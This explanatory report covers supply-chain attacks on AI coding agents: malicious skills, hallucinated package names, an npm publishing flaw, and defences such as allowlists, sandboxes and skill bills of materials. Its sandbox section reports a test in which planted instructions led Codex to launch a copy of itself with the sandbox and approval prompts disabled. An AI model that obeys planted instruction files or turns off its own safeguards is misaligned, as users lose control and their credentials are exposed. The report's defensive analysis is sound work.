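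Criminals also use project files. Google Cloud describes a settings file that a code editor processes when a developer opens the project's folder. The file led the user to download and run code from the internet. A Mandiant analyst confirmed that it was malicious, and Google linked it to a known group of attackers. An AGENTS.md file reaches an agent in much the same way as this settings file reached the editor.

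### DeepSeek-Claw

DeepSeek-Claw, the OpenClaw skill that CERT-EU described in June 2026, also came with malicious installation instructions. According to *SKILLLITE*, the skill tricked both developers and AI agents into running them. Its name presumably helped, because DeepSeek is a well-known maker of AI models.

Whoever installed the skill trusted its setup procedure, and the malicious steps in it would normally have run with the access of the person or agent that carried them out. The same instructions worked on both people and agents, so a control built into the agent would have covered only some of the victims, whereas one on the computer or the company's network could have covered them all.

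### Package names that nobody has registered

An agent can also choose a bad package without any instructions from an attacker. Language models sometimes invent plausible package names. Normally this is harmless because the package does not exist and the installation fails. But an attacker who learns which names a model tends to invent can publish malware under one of them. The next attempt to install that package then succeeds, and the agent gets no error message to show that anything is wrong.

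In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models recommend packages that don't exist. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open models did not exist. When the researchers ran prompts that had produced an invented name ten more times, 43% of the names came up every time. This makes the attack practical, because an attacker can find names to register by asking the model the same questions its users ask.

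Those models are now old, and their error rates are a poor guide to current agents, which can look up a package before installing it. A 2026 study found that agents can also get unregistered names from companies' own websites. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes the study, in which researchers at an Israeli startup scanned 6,214 websites of defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology companies. They looked for llms.txt and llms-full.txt, files that present a website's contents to language models. On 120 of the sites, or just under 2%, the files mentioned at least one package or web address that nobody had registered.

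The researchers registered a few of the names and published packages that contacted their server when run. The first contact came within an hour. According to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*, agents ran the test code inside corporate networks. TechRadar attributes the danger to documentation that is outdated or invented by AI.

The study counted faulty websites and did not measure how often current models invent names, but it shows that an agent can end up with an unregistered name even if its model never invents one. A company can prevent this by checking that every package and address in its documentation exists and belongs to the right owner. Software can do most of that checking, which should include old pages because a name can become available after its owner gives it up.

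### Trusted packages that someone else could publish

Even the right package can become dangerous if a stranger can publish its next version. A flaw in npm's Trusted Publishing made this possible. The security company Bloom called the flaw SlugFest.

Trusted Publishing lets developers release packages without storing a long-lived token that a thief could copy. The package's owner tells npm which GitHub project may publish it, and npm then accepts releases from that project's automated builds. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that npm identified the project by its name instead of its permanent ID. If a developer renamed a GitHub account and left the old name free, a stranger could presumably register that name, recreate the project and publish a new version of the package without stealing any credentials.

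Bloom found more than 1,500 vulnerable packages, with more than 10 million downloads in total. That is under 7,000 each on average, so most were probably not widely used. But agents do not necessarily choose popular packages, and installing one package can also install many others that the developer has never heard of. GitHub, which owns npm, released a fix on October 2, 2026, almost four months after Bloom reported the flaw.

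Adebayo also reports that, according to Bloom, agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical work computer and can install nearly 350 on a developer's. Bloom also reports two or three direct installations a day on developers' machines, or at most about 90 a month, so the figure of 350 is probably for the busiest machines. The data come from dozens of Bloom's client organisations, and Bloom benefits from making the problem look large, but it is easy to believe that agents install a lot of software.

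Bloom says it stopped a customer's agent from installing one of the vulnerable packages. This shows that agents try to install such packages, but it is not evidence of an attack, because a vulnerable package is harmless until someone takes it over.

### Approval before installation

The most direct control is to have the agent ask the user before it installs anything. An alert user could have stopped the function-color installation, especially if the prompt showed that the instruction came from a file in Downloads.

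An agent that asks about every package can produce too many prompts. A developer whose computer receives 350 packages a month would have to answer about 16 prompts every working day. At one minute each, that takes nearly six hours a month, and one minute is not enough to examine a package properly. As with OAuth consent screens, people may start approving the prompts by habit, which security specialists call approval fatigue.

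Forever's tests provide only weak evidence on how well approval works. Cornelißen credits the approval prompt with stopping the attack on Claude Code in half the cases. But Markovic reports that Claude Code often refuses suspicious changes on its own, so some of those attempts may have failed before anyone was asked to approve them. The tests also can't show what a busy developer would do after approving fifteen harmless requests that day.

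Some agents now approve their own commands to reduce interruptions. The AI Now Institute's attack worked on the default configurations of two such modes, Claude Code's "auto-mode" and Codex's "auto-review", according to ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity*. These modes may still stop obvious mistakes, but they don't replace human approval when the agent reads a stranger's code.

It makes more sense to save approval prompts for unusual actions. In both of Forever's tests, the important step was a change to the agent's own settings. Agents rarely need to make such changes, so users could approve each one without much inconvenience. The prompt should explain the effect in plain language, for example that all requests will now go to a different company's server. For package installs, the agent could ask only when the user's company hasn't already approved the package.

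### Lists of allowed packages

A company can keep a list of the packages its agents may install. Such a list would have blocked function-color, and it works well against invented names because a package that nobody has reviewed won't be on it. It does not depend on the agent recognising an attack.

A list of package names alone would not have stopped someone from exploiting the Trusted Publishing flaw, because the package would already have been on the list. The company also has to pin each package to a reviewed version.

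The main drawback is the delay when a developer needs a new package. Suppose each developer's computer receives 350 packages a month and one in twenty is not yet on the list. Each developer would then make about 17 requests a month, and a company with 100 developers would have to handle about 1,700, although many would be for the same packages. A small company may not have anyone to do this, so it could start with a list for unattended agents and let developers approve other packages themselves.

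The company also has to enforce the list outside the agent. According to David, the planted file started the installation through macOS to run it outside Codex's control, so a rule in Codex's settings might not have applied. The company could run its own registry with only approved packages and block access to public registries. This also covers developers who type the installation command themselves.

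### A waiting period for new releases

A simpler rule is to refuse any package version less than, say, a week old. This gives other people time to find malware first and requires no review. The rule would have prevented harm from the two malicious Python packages in the Paperclip attack, because researchers identified both within two hours. It would also have blocked the startup's newly registered test packages, one of which made contact within an hour. The delay would also have given the real owner a chance to notice a malicious release made through the Trusted Publishing flaw.

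A waiting period would not have stopped function-color, whose campaign had been running for about two years when researchers caught it. Waiting periods work best in registries where many people look for malware, and would help less with skills. The malicious Paperclip skills stayed on skills.sh for 22 days.

The rule also delays security fixes, sometimes for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Companies therefore need a way to make exceptions and someone to decide when to use it. For most other updates, waiting a week causes developers few problems, so this is probably the best control for a small team to adopt first.

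### Sandboxes

Package controls don't stop an instruction that steals a token without installing anything, as in the Claude Code test. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* cites a review of 78 studies which found that attackers can get past many published defences by adapting their text to them. The article recommends limiting what an agent can do, including which files it can change and which servers it can contact.

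A sandbox can impose these limits, but in the Codex test the agent got around its sandbox. The sandbox blocked the network access that the installation needed, so Codex started a second copy of itself with both the sandbox and the approval prompts turned off. David reports that the planted file contained instructions to do this, while Cornelißen quotes Forever's description of the option as "a flag the model wrote itself".

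The sandbox should therefore be one the agent cannot change, such as a virtual machine or container that the user or company controls. The agent's settings should be read-only inside it. If the company also limits network access to a short list of servers, a changed setting can't send the user's token to a server outside that list.

An agent without network access can't install packages, look up documentation or test a program that uses an outside service, so developers have extra setup work to allow the servers each project needs. Limiting the agent to those servers doesn't prevent every attack. If GitHub is allowed, for example, an attacker could have the agent upload stolen files to a GitHub account.

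### Limits on which folders supply instructions

Users can avoid the Downloads attack by starting agents only in a project folder they know. For a quick task with a downloaded file, Cornelißen suggests making an empty folder. It should be outside Downloads so that Claude Code doesn't also read instructions from Downloads. This takes a few seconds and is worth doing, but a company can't rely on every employee to remember it.

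Forever's researchers seem to overstate the case when they write that there is "nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch" because the agents did what their makers designed them to do. Operating systems already ask before running a program from the internet, and agents could treat instruction files similarly. An agent could ignore AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder, or ask the user before following an instruction file that is new or has changed since the last session. Most projects rarely change these files, so the extra prompts would not be much of a burden.

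Such a check would also have revealed the file that NVIDIA's malicious library wrote, if the agent had checked again during the session. It would help less with a project the user has just copied from GitHub, because every file there is new. The user would have to read the instructions, and the planted file in Forever's case was so long and dull that many people would probably have stopped before the end.

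Anyone who finds an unexpected instruction file in Downloads should delete it and check the agent's settings, because deleting the file does not remove unknown MCP servers or restore changed server addresses. A stolen token can also keep working, so the user should revoke it and log in again. Forever advises treating any computer with function-color installed as compromised.

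## Bills of materials for agent skills

A company can follow Forever's advice about function-color only if it knows which of its computers have the package. For ordinary programs, a software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in machine-readable form. When a component proves dangerous, a company can search its SBOMs for every program that contains it instead of examining each program by hand. But skills rarely declare their dependencies, and the standard tools for making SBOMs miss most of them.

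### What an SBOM contains

The US government's current guidance is CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which replaced a 2021 version in July. (CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.) It has 17 fields:

- Eight describe each component: its name, version, producer, licence, identifiers, relationship to other components, hash, and the method used to calculate the hash.
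- Nine describe the SBOM itself: its author, the author's digital signature, its date and version, the name and version of the tool that made it, the name and version of its data format, and the stage of development at which the author made it.

Ten of the fields are new, including the hash and the licence. An SBOM should also cover indirect dependencies, the components that other components need. CISA wants companies to be able to conclude that a new flaw doesn't affect them if the flawed component is not in their SBOM. This conclusion is safe only if the SBOM is complete, so SBOM authors should state clearly what they don't know.

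Two formats for bills of materials are widely used. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, and SPDX is a Linux Foundation project. According to the CycloneDX project, more than 300 tools use its format.

### An invented skill, line by line

Suppose an accountant uses a skill called invoice-reminder. Following the instructions in its SKILL.md, the agent finds overdue invoices in a spreadsheet, runs a script that makes a PDF reminder for each customer, and emails the reminders through an OAuth grant that covers the accountant's mailbox. The script needs two Python packages, openpyxl for reading spreadsheets and reportlab for making PDFs, and a standard file in the skill's folder lists both with exact versions. SKILL.md also includes an instruction to take the wording of the reminders from a page on the skill author's website.

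| Part of the skill | What an ordinary SBOM records | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| The skill as a whole | Name, version and producer, if someone lists it as a component | Often the entire skill, if the accountant copied the folder by hand |
| SKILL.md | Usually nothing, or at most a file name and hash | The instructions |
| The script | Sometimes a file name and hash | What the script does |
| openpyxl | Name, version, producer, licence, identifier, hash and dependencies | Little that matters here |
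| reportlab | The same details as for openpyxl | Little that matters here |
| The web page | Nothing | The address, the text and any later changes |
| The email permission | Nothing | The scope, the mailbox and who approved the grant |

If someone published a malicious version of openpyxl, the company could quickly find out that the accountant's skill used it. But an attacker who took over the author's website could change the reminders so that customers paid into a different bank account, and nothing in the SBOM would change.

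CISA's guidance allows some of these omissions. Authors may leave out files that are not code, although they can include ones that matter for security, such as configuration files. SKILL.md is ordinary text, but it controls the agent at least as much as a configuration file does, so it makes sense to include it. CISA also describes the hash as the hash of an executable file, which suits the script better than the instructions in SKILL.md.

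CISA treats code that a developer copies from another project as a dependency and suggests listing it as one. This would also work for skills that people copy into a folder, but only if someone knows about the copy.

### What SBOM tools find in real skills

The invented skill lists its packages in a standard file, but many real skills mention them only in a sentence or a command. Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Skills Are Not Islands*, tested five common SBOM tools on 500 skills. Two researchers had first read the skills and found 1,586 dependencies: 436 packages, 708 other skills, and 442 outside services such as MCP servers.

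The results are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of a tool's findings that are correct) with recall (the share of real dependencies that it finds). A perfect score is 1. The best ordinary tool, ScanCode, scored 0.25 and found 18% of the dependencies. This comparison is harsh because these tools are not designed to look for skills or outside services. On packages alone, the best score was 0.58, from a Microsoft tool that missed 44% of them. Jia and colleagues' own tool scored 0.95 on a test they designed.

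They then ran their tool on 1,434,046 skills from SkillsMP. Almost all had a name and a description. Only 20% gave a version, 11% gave a licence, and 1.4% had a field for dependencies, although 37% had dependencies.

The names are also poor identifiers. About 59% of the skills shared a name with at least one other, and nearly all of those had different contents. A warning about the malicious google-workspace skill, for example, could lead a company to delete a different skill with the same name, or to overlook a renamed copy of the malicious one.

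A skill can also bring in many packages indirectly. One called windows-95-web-designer names three other skills and no packages, but those three lead to 1,754 packages, including optional dependencies that a user might not install. Jia and colleagues also found copies of clawhub1, a skill that researchers had already reported as malicious, in a GitHub collection where other skills could load them. A company that checked only the skills it had installed directly could miss such a copy.

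### Proposals for a fuller list

AI bills of materials extend SBOMs to models and the data used to train them. CycloneDX has supported this since version 1.5, released in June 2023. None of CISA's 17 fields is specific to AI, but CISA and its G7 partners published separate minimum elements for AI in May 2026. The accountant's company could use a list of models and data to find out which language model the agent used, but not what instructions the skill contained.

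OWASP wants inventories for agents to also cover MCP servers, agent frameworks, connectors to other services, and external registries, according to VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance*.

An agent bill of materials also describes how these parts connect. *AgentFlow* (2026) proposes recording which agents can call which tools, what those tools can access, and which safeguards protect important actions. For invoice-reminder, this could show that the same agent reads customer records and sends email, which would help a thief steal those records. *AgentFlow* works out these connections from the agent's source code, so it may miss a permission that the user grants later.

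Other proposals focus on skills:

- SkillBOM, from Jia and colleagues, lists each skill as a component and links it to the packages, services and other skills it needs.
- The Agent Skill Bill of Materials in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) adds a content hash, declared permissions, a trust score and known security problems.
- The "semantic SBOM" in *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) states what a skill is for, which models it works with and which tools it may call. The agent's software would enforce this when it loads the skill.
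- The Skill-BOM in *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) covers a single run of an agent and distinguishes the skills it activated from those that were only installed.

The permissions are the weak point of the second proposal because the skill itself declares them, and a malicious author has no reason to declare them honestly. The semantic SBOM would reduce this problem by blocking tools that the skill had not declared, although a malicious author could declare more tools.

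A record of each run would be most useful after an attack. The accountant could see which days the agent used invoice-reminder and warn the customers who received reminders on those days. Companies would have to collect and match more logs, which *Harnessing Agent Skills* acknowledges as a drawback. The logs would also need to include a copy of the web page to show what the agent had read.

### The Oxford-led paper

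*Execution-bound advisory automation for agentic AI* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, May 2026) addresses the separate problem of SBOMs producing too many warnings. It cites an estimate that about 95% of the vulnerabilities in listed components can't be exploited in the finished product. For instance, reportlab might have a flaw in a feature that the invoice script never uses.

The system combines a software bill of materials (SBOM) and an AI bill of materials with records of what the software does while it runs. It uses these to assess whether an attacker could exploit a known flaw in that particular installation. It achieved an F1 score of 0.93 and produced up to 42% fewer false alarms than matching an SBOM against a list of known flaws.

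The test was run under controlled conditions on about 10,000 component entries in artificial agent systems, each with 50 to 5,000 components. Radanliev and colleagues present the results as evidence that the method is feasible, not as a measure of its accuracy in real companies. The score also does not show how well the method would find malicious skills, because the task was to assess known vulnerabilities.

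### What CycloneDX and SPDX can express about skills

CycloneDX 1.7 came out in October 2025, and the standards body Ecma International adopted it that December as *Standard ECMA-424* (2025). The standard covers software, hardware, services and machine-learning models, but it has no separate kind of bill of materials for agents or skills.

A company can still enter a skill as a general component. The Agent Skill Bill of Materials records skills this way in a format compatible with CycloneDX 1.6, and OWASP's *AgBOM with CycloneDX* gives an unfinished example for a whole agent. But without an agreed convention, two tools may record the same skill differently, and a search that works on a company's own bill of materials may fail on its supplier's.

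CycloneDX announced version 2.0 for fall 2026 and expected Ecma's approval in December. This version can record what an agent may do, which tools it may call, where a person has to approve an action, and what the agent has done. It could therefore record the permission to send email, but the announcement does not mention skills.

Version 2.0 also lets a supplier and an independent reviewer record conflicting conclusions in the same document, each with evidence. This would be useful for skills, since researchers have disagreed about which ones are malicious.

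SPDX (2026) released a first candidate for version 3.1 for testing on January 26 and had not announced a final version by September 9. Bennet (2026), in *What's new in SPDX 3.1*, lists updated sections for AI and datasets and new ones for services and operations. Version 3.1 can describe 76 types of relationship between items, up from 59. None of the sections is specifically for skills.

### The OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10

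OWASP published the first full version of its Agentic Skills Top 10 on August 17, 2026, according to Adversa AI, a security company whose researchers helped review it. Ankerholz (2026), in *Top 10 Agentic Skills Risks from OWASP*, gives the ten risks and their severity:

| Risk | Severity | The problem |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | Critical | A skill looks legitimate but hides an attack |
| Supply chain compromise | Critical | Attackers take over accounts or flood a registry that doesn't verify where skills come from |
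| Over-privileged skills | High | A skill has more access than its task needs |
| Insecure metadata | High | False names or permissions mislead users |
| Untrusted external instructions | High | The agent follows a web page or remote file that someone can change |
| Weak isolation | High | A skill runs with all of the agent's access and no sandbox |
| Update drift | Medium | Installed skills no longer match the versions known to be good |
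| Poor scanning | Medium | Scanners miss harmful instructions in ordinary language |
| No governance | Medium | Employees install skills that the security team can't see, approve or revoke |
| Cross-platform reuse | Medium | A skill loses its protections when someone moves it to another agent |

An earlier OWASP draft recommends inventories under "No governance", together with audits and identity controls. A medium rating seems reasonable because a missing inventory doesn't cause an attack. Without an inventory, however, a malicious skill may stay on employees' computers long after its registry has removed it.

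The draft listed unsafe deserialization, a programming mistake that can let a data file run code, as the fifth risk. The final version lists untrusted external instructions fifth instead, the method AIR used in its June test. OWASP also provides a checklist for assessing skills, with examples of the evidence to look for.

### Is package security enough?

Some people think skills mainly need the protections that software packages already have. The TechRadar opinion piece *AI agent skills are becoming the next enterprise supply chain risk* compares skills to open-source packages, which companies also reused quickly without clear ownership. Jia and colleagues recommend tools modelled on npm's. Each skill would list its dependencies in a standard form, developers would record exact versions and sources, and a command would warn users about dangerous dependencies.

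Others argue that these methods don't fit text that steers an agent. Adversa AI calls a skill "prose that executes". In its view, package security is designed for code that a company can hash, sign and compare, while defences against prompt injection are designed for hostile text that arrives as data while the agent is working. A skill, by contrast, is text that the user has deliberately installed. *Towards an Agent Operating System* adds that skills have no formal statement of their requirements or side effects, and that the same skill can perform worse with a different model.

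Adversa AI overstates the difference, because hashes, signatures and comparisons work just as well on text as on code. Its argument is stronger for identifying harm. An attacker can reword a sentence in SKILL.md without changing its effect, but the hash will change, so a search for the old hash would miss the new skill. Attackers can rewrite code too, but companies can at least search shared records of vulnerable package versions.

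Skills have no agreed equivalent. Radanliev and colleagues point out that the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX), a standard way to state whether a flaw affects a product, can't describe a flaw that has no identifier. A harmful sentence in a skill usually doesn't have an identifier.

There is also no agreed test for whether a skill is harmful, and even people who reviewed the same skills by hand disagreed about many of them.

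Package security is still the better guide to what registries should do now. Registries could give every skill a permanent identifier and publish a list of removed skills with their hashes, without first agreeing on a general test for harmful text. This would help companies find exact copies of known malware, which was a large part of the problem on ClawHub. People would still need to review new and reworded attacks.

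### What an inventory cannot do

An inventory does not block an attack. If a company had listed AIR's test skill and the address it linked to, its agents would still have followed the changed page. The company would need a separate control, such as a sandbox or an approval prompt, to stop them.

An inventory also doesn't show intent. A legitimate email skill and one that secretly copies messages to an attacker could have almost identical entries, because both may use the same packages and permissions. Schleifer (2026) makes a similar point when introducing an interview with the SBOM pioneer Allan Friedman in *Software Transparency Is Changing*, saying that knowing what is inside software is only a first step.

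A bill of materials is most useful after someone discovers an attack. When the malicious Paperclip skills came to light, a company with an up-to-date list could have found the affected computers and replaced the credentials stored there without asking every employee or searching every machine. The list is of little use unless someone follows the warnings and compares them with it.

### Legal duties

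The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements, which include software, to provide a software bill of materials (SBOM) as part of their technical documentation. According to *SBOMs Under Pressure* (Trent, 2026), manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since September 11, 2026, and most of the other rules apply from December 11, 2027.

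The Act has no specific rules for agent skills. A skill that comes with a commercial agent is probably part of that product, so the manufacturer may have to list it in the SBOM. A free skill that a hobbyist publishes on ClawHub is probably outside the Act, which covers products supplied commercially. It is less clear whether the Act covers a skill that a company gives away to promote a paid service. The SBOM duty falls on manufacturers, so a company that only installs skills for its own staff would not have to list them under this rule.

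Even where the Act applies, an SBOM may leave out much of what an agent uses. LeMagIT's *Cyber Resilience Act* reports that speakers at the Open Source Summit in Prague considered the Act's SBOM checks already outdated because of heavy use of generative AI. Trent warns that AI coding assistants add code and dependencies that ordinary SBOMs never list. These gaps are a good reason to improve SBOMs, but an incomplete one can still help a company find a dangerous package.

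CISA's minimum elements, the EU's AI Act and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, do not clearly require an ordinary company to list the skills its employees install. CISA's minimum elements create no new requirements. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* cites the AI Act and NIST's framework as reasons to keep inventories, but the Act's documentation duties apply mainly to high-risk systems and large general-purpose models, and the framework is voluntary.

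### Keeping a list of installed skills

Nobody appears to have published a reliable figure for how many organisations keep a bill of materials for their agent skills. CISA reports that more organisations now use SBOMs, but a company can have SBOMs for all its purchased software and still know nothing about the skills on an employee's laptop. OWASP included "No governance", which suggests its experts consider the problem important but doesn't show how common it is.

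The first version of a list need not be difficult to make. Every skill has a SKILL.md file, so a company can search its computers for files with that name and calculate a hash for each folder. The same search can also look for AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. For each skill, it helps to record:

- where it came from and which version it is
- the hash of the whole folder
- which employees use it, and who is responsible for removing it if necessary
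- which outside addresses it tells the agent to read
- which accounts the agent can use while following it

The search can fill in the hash and find many of the addresses, but someone usually has to check the accounts. If a company has 200 employees with ten skills each, the search would find 2,000 folders, but many might be identical, leaving only 150 different skills. Checking those at ten minutes each would take 25 hours. The company could start with skills used by agents that can access email, customer records or payment systems.

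A search of company computers misses personal machines and agents that run on other companies' servers. The results become outdated as soon as someone installs another skill, so the company has to repeat the search. If employees install skills only from a repository the company controls, that repository can automatically keep most of the list of installed skills up to date.

Whichever method a company uses, it should record each skill's source at installation. Jia and colleagues cite a report in which Claude Code users say that copied skills lose the address and version of the original. Without that information, the company may be unable to tell whether a warning about the original also applies to its copy.
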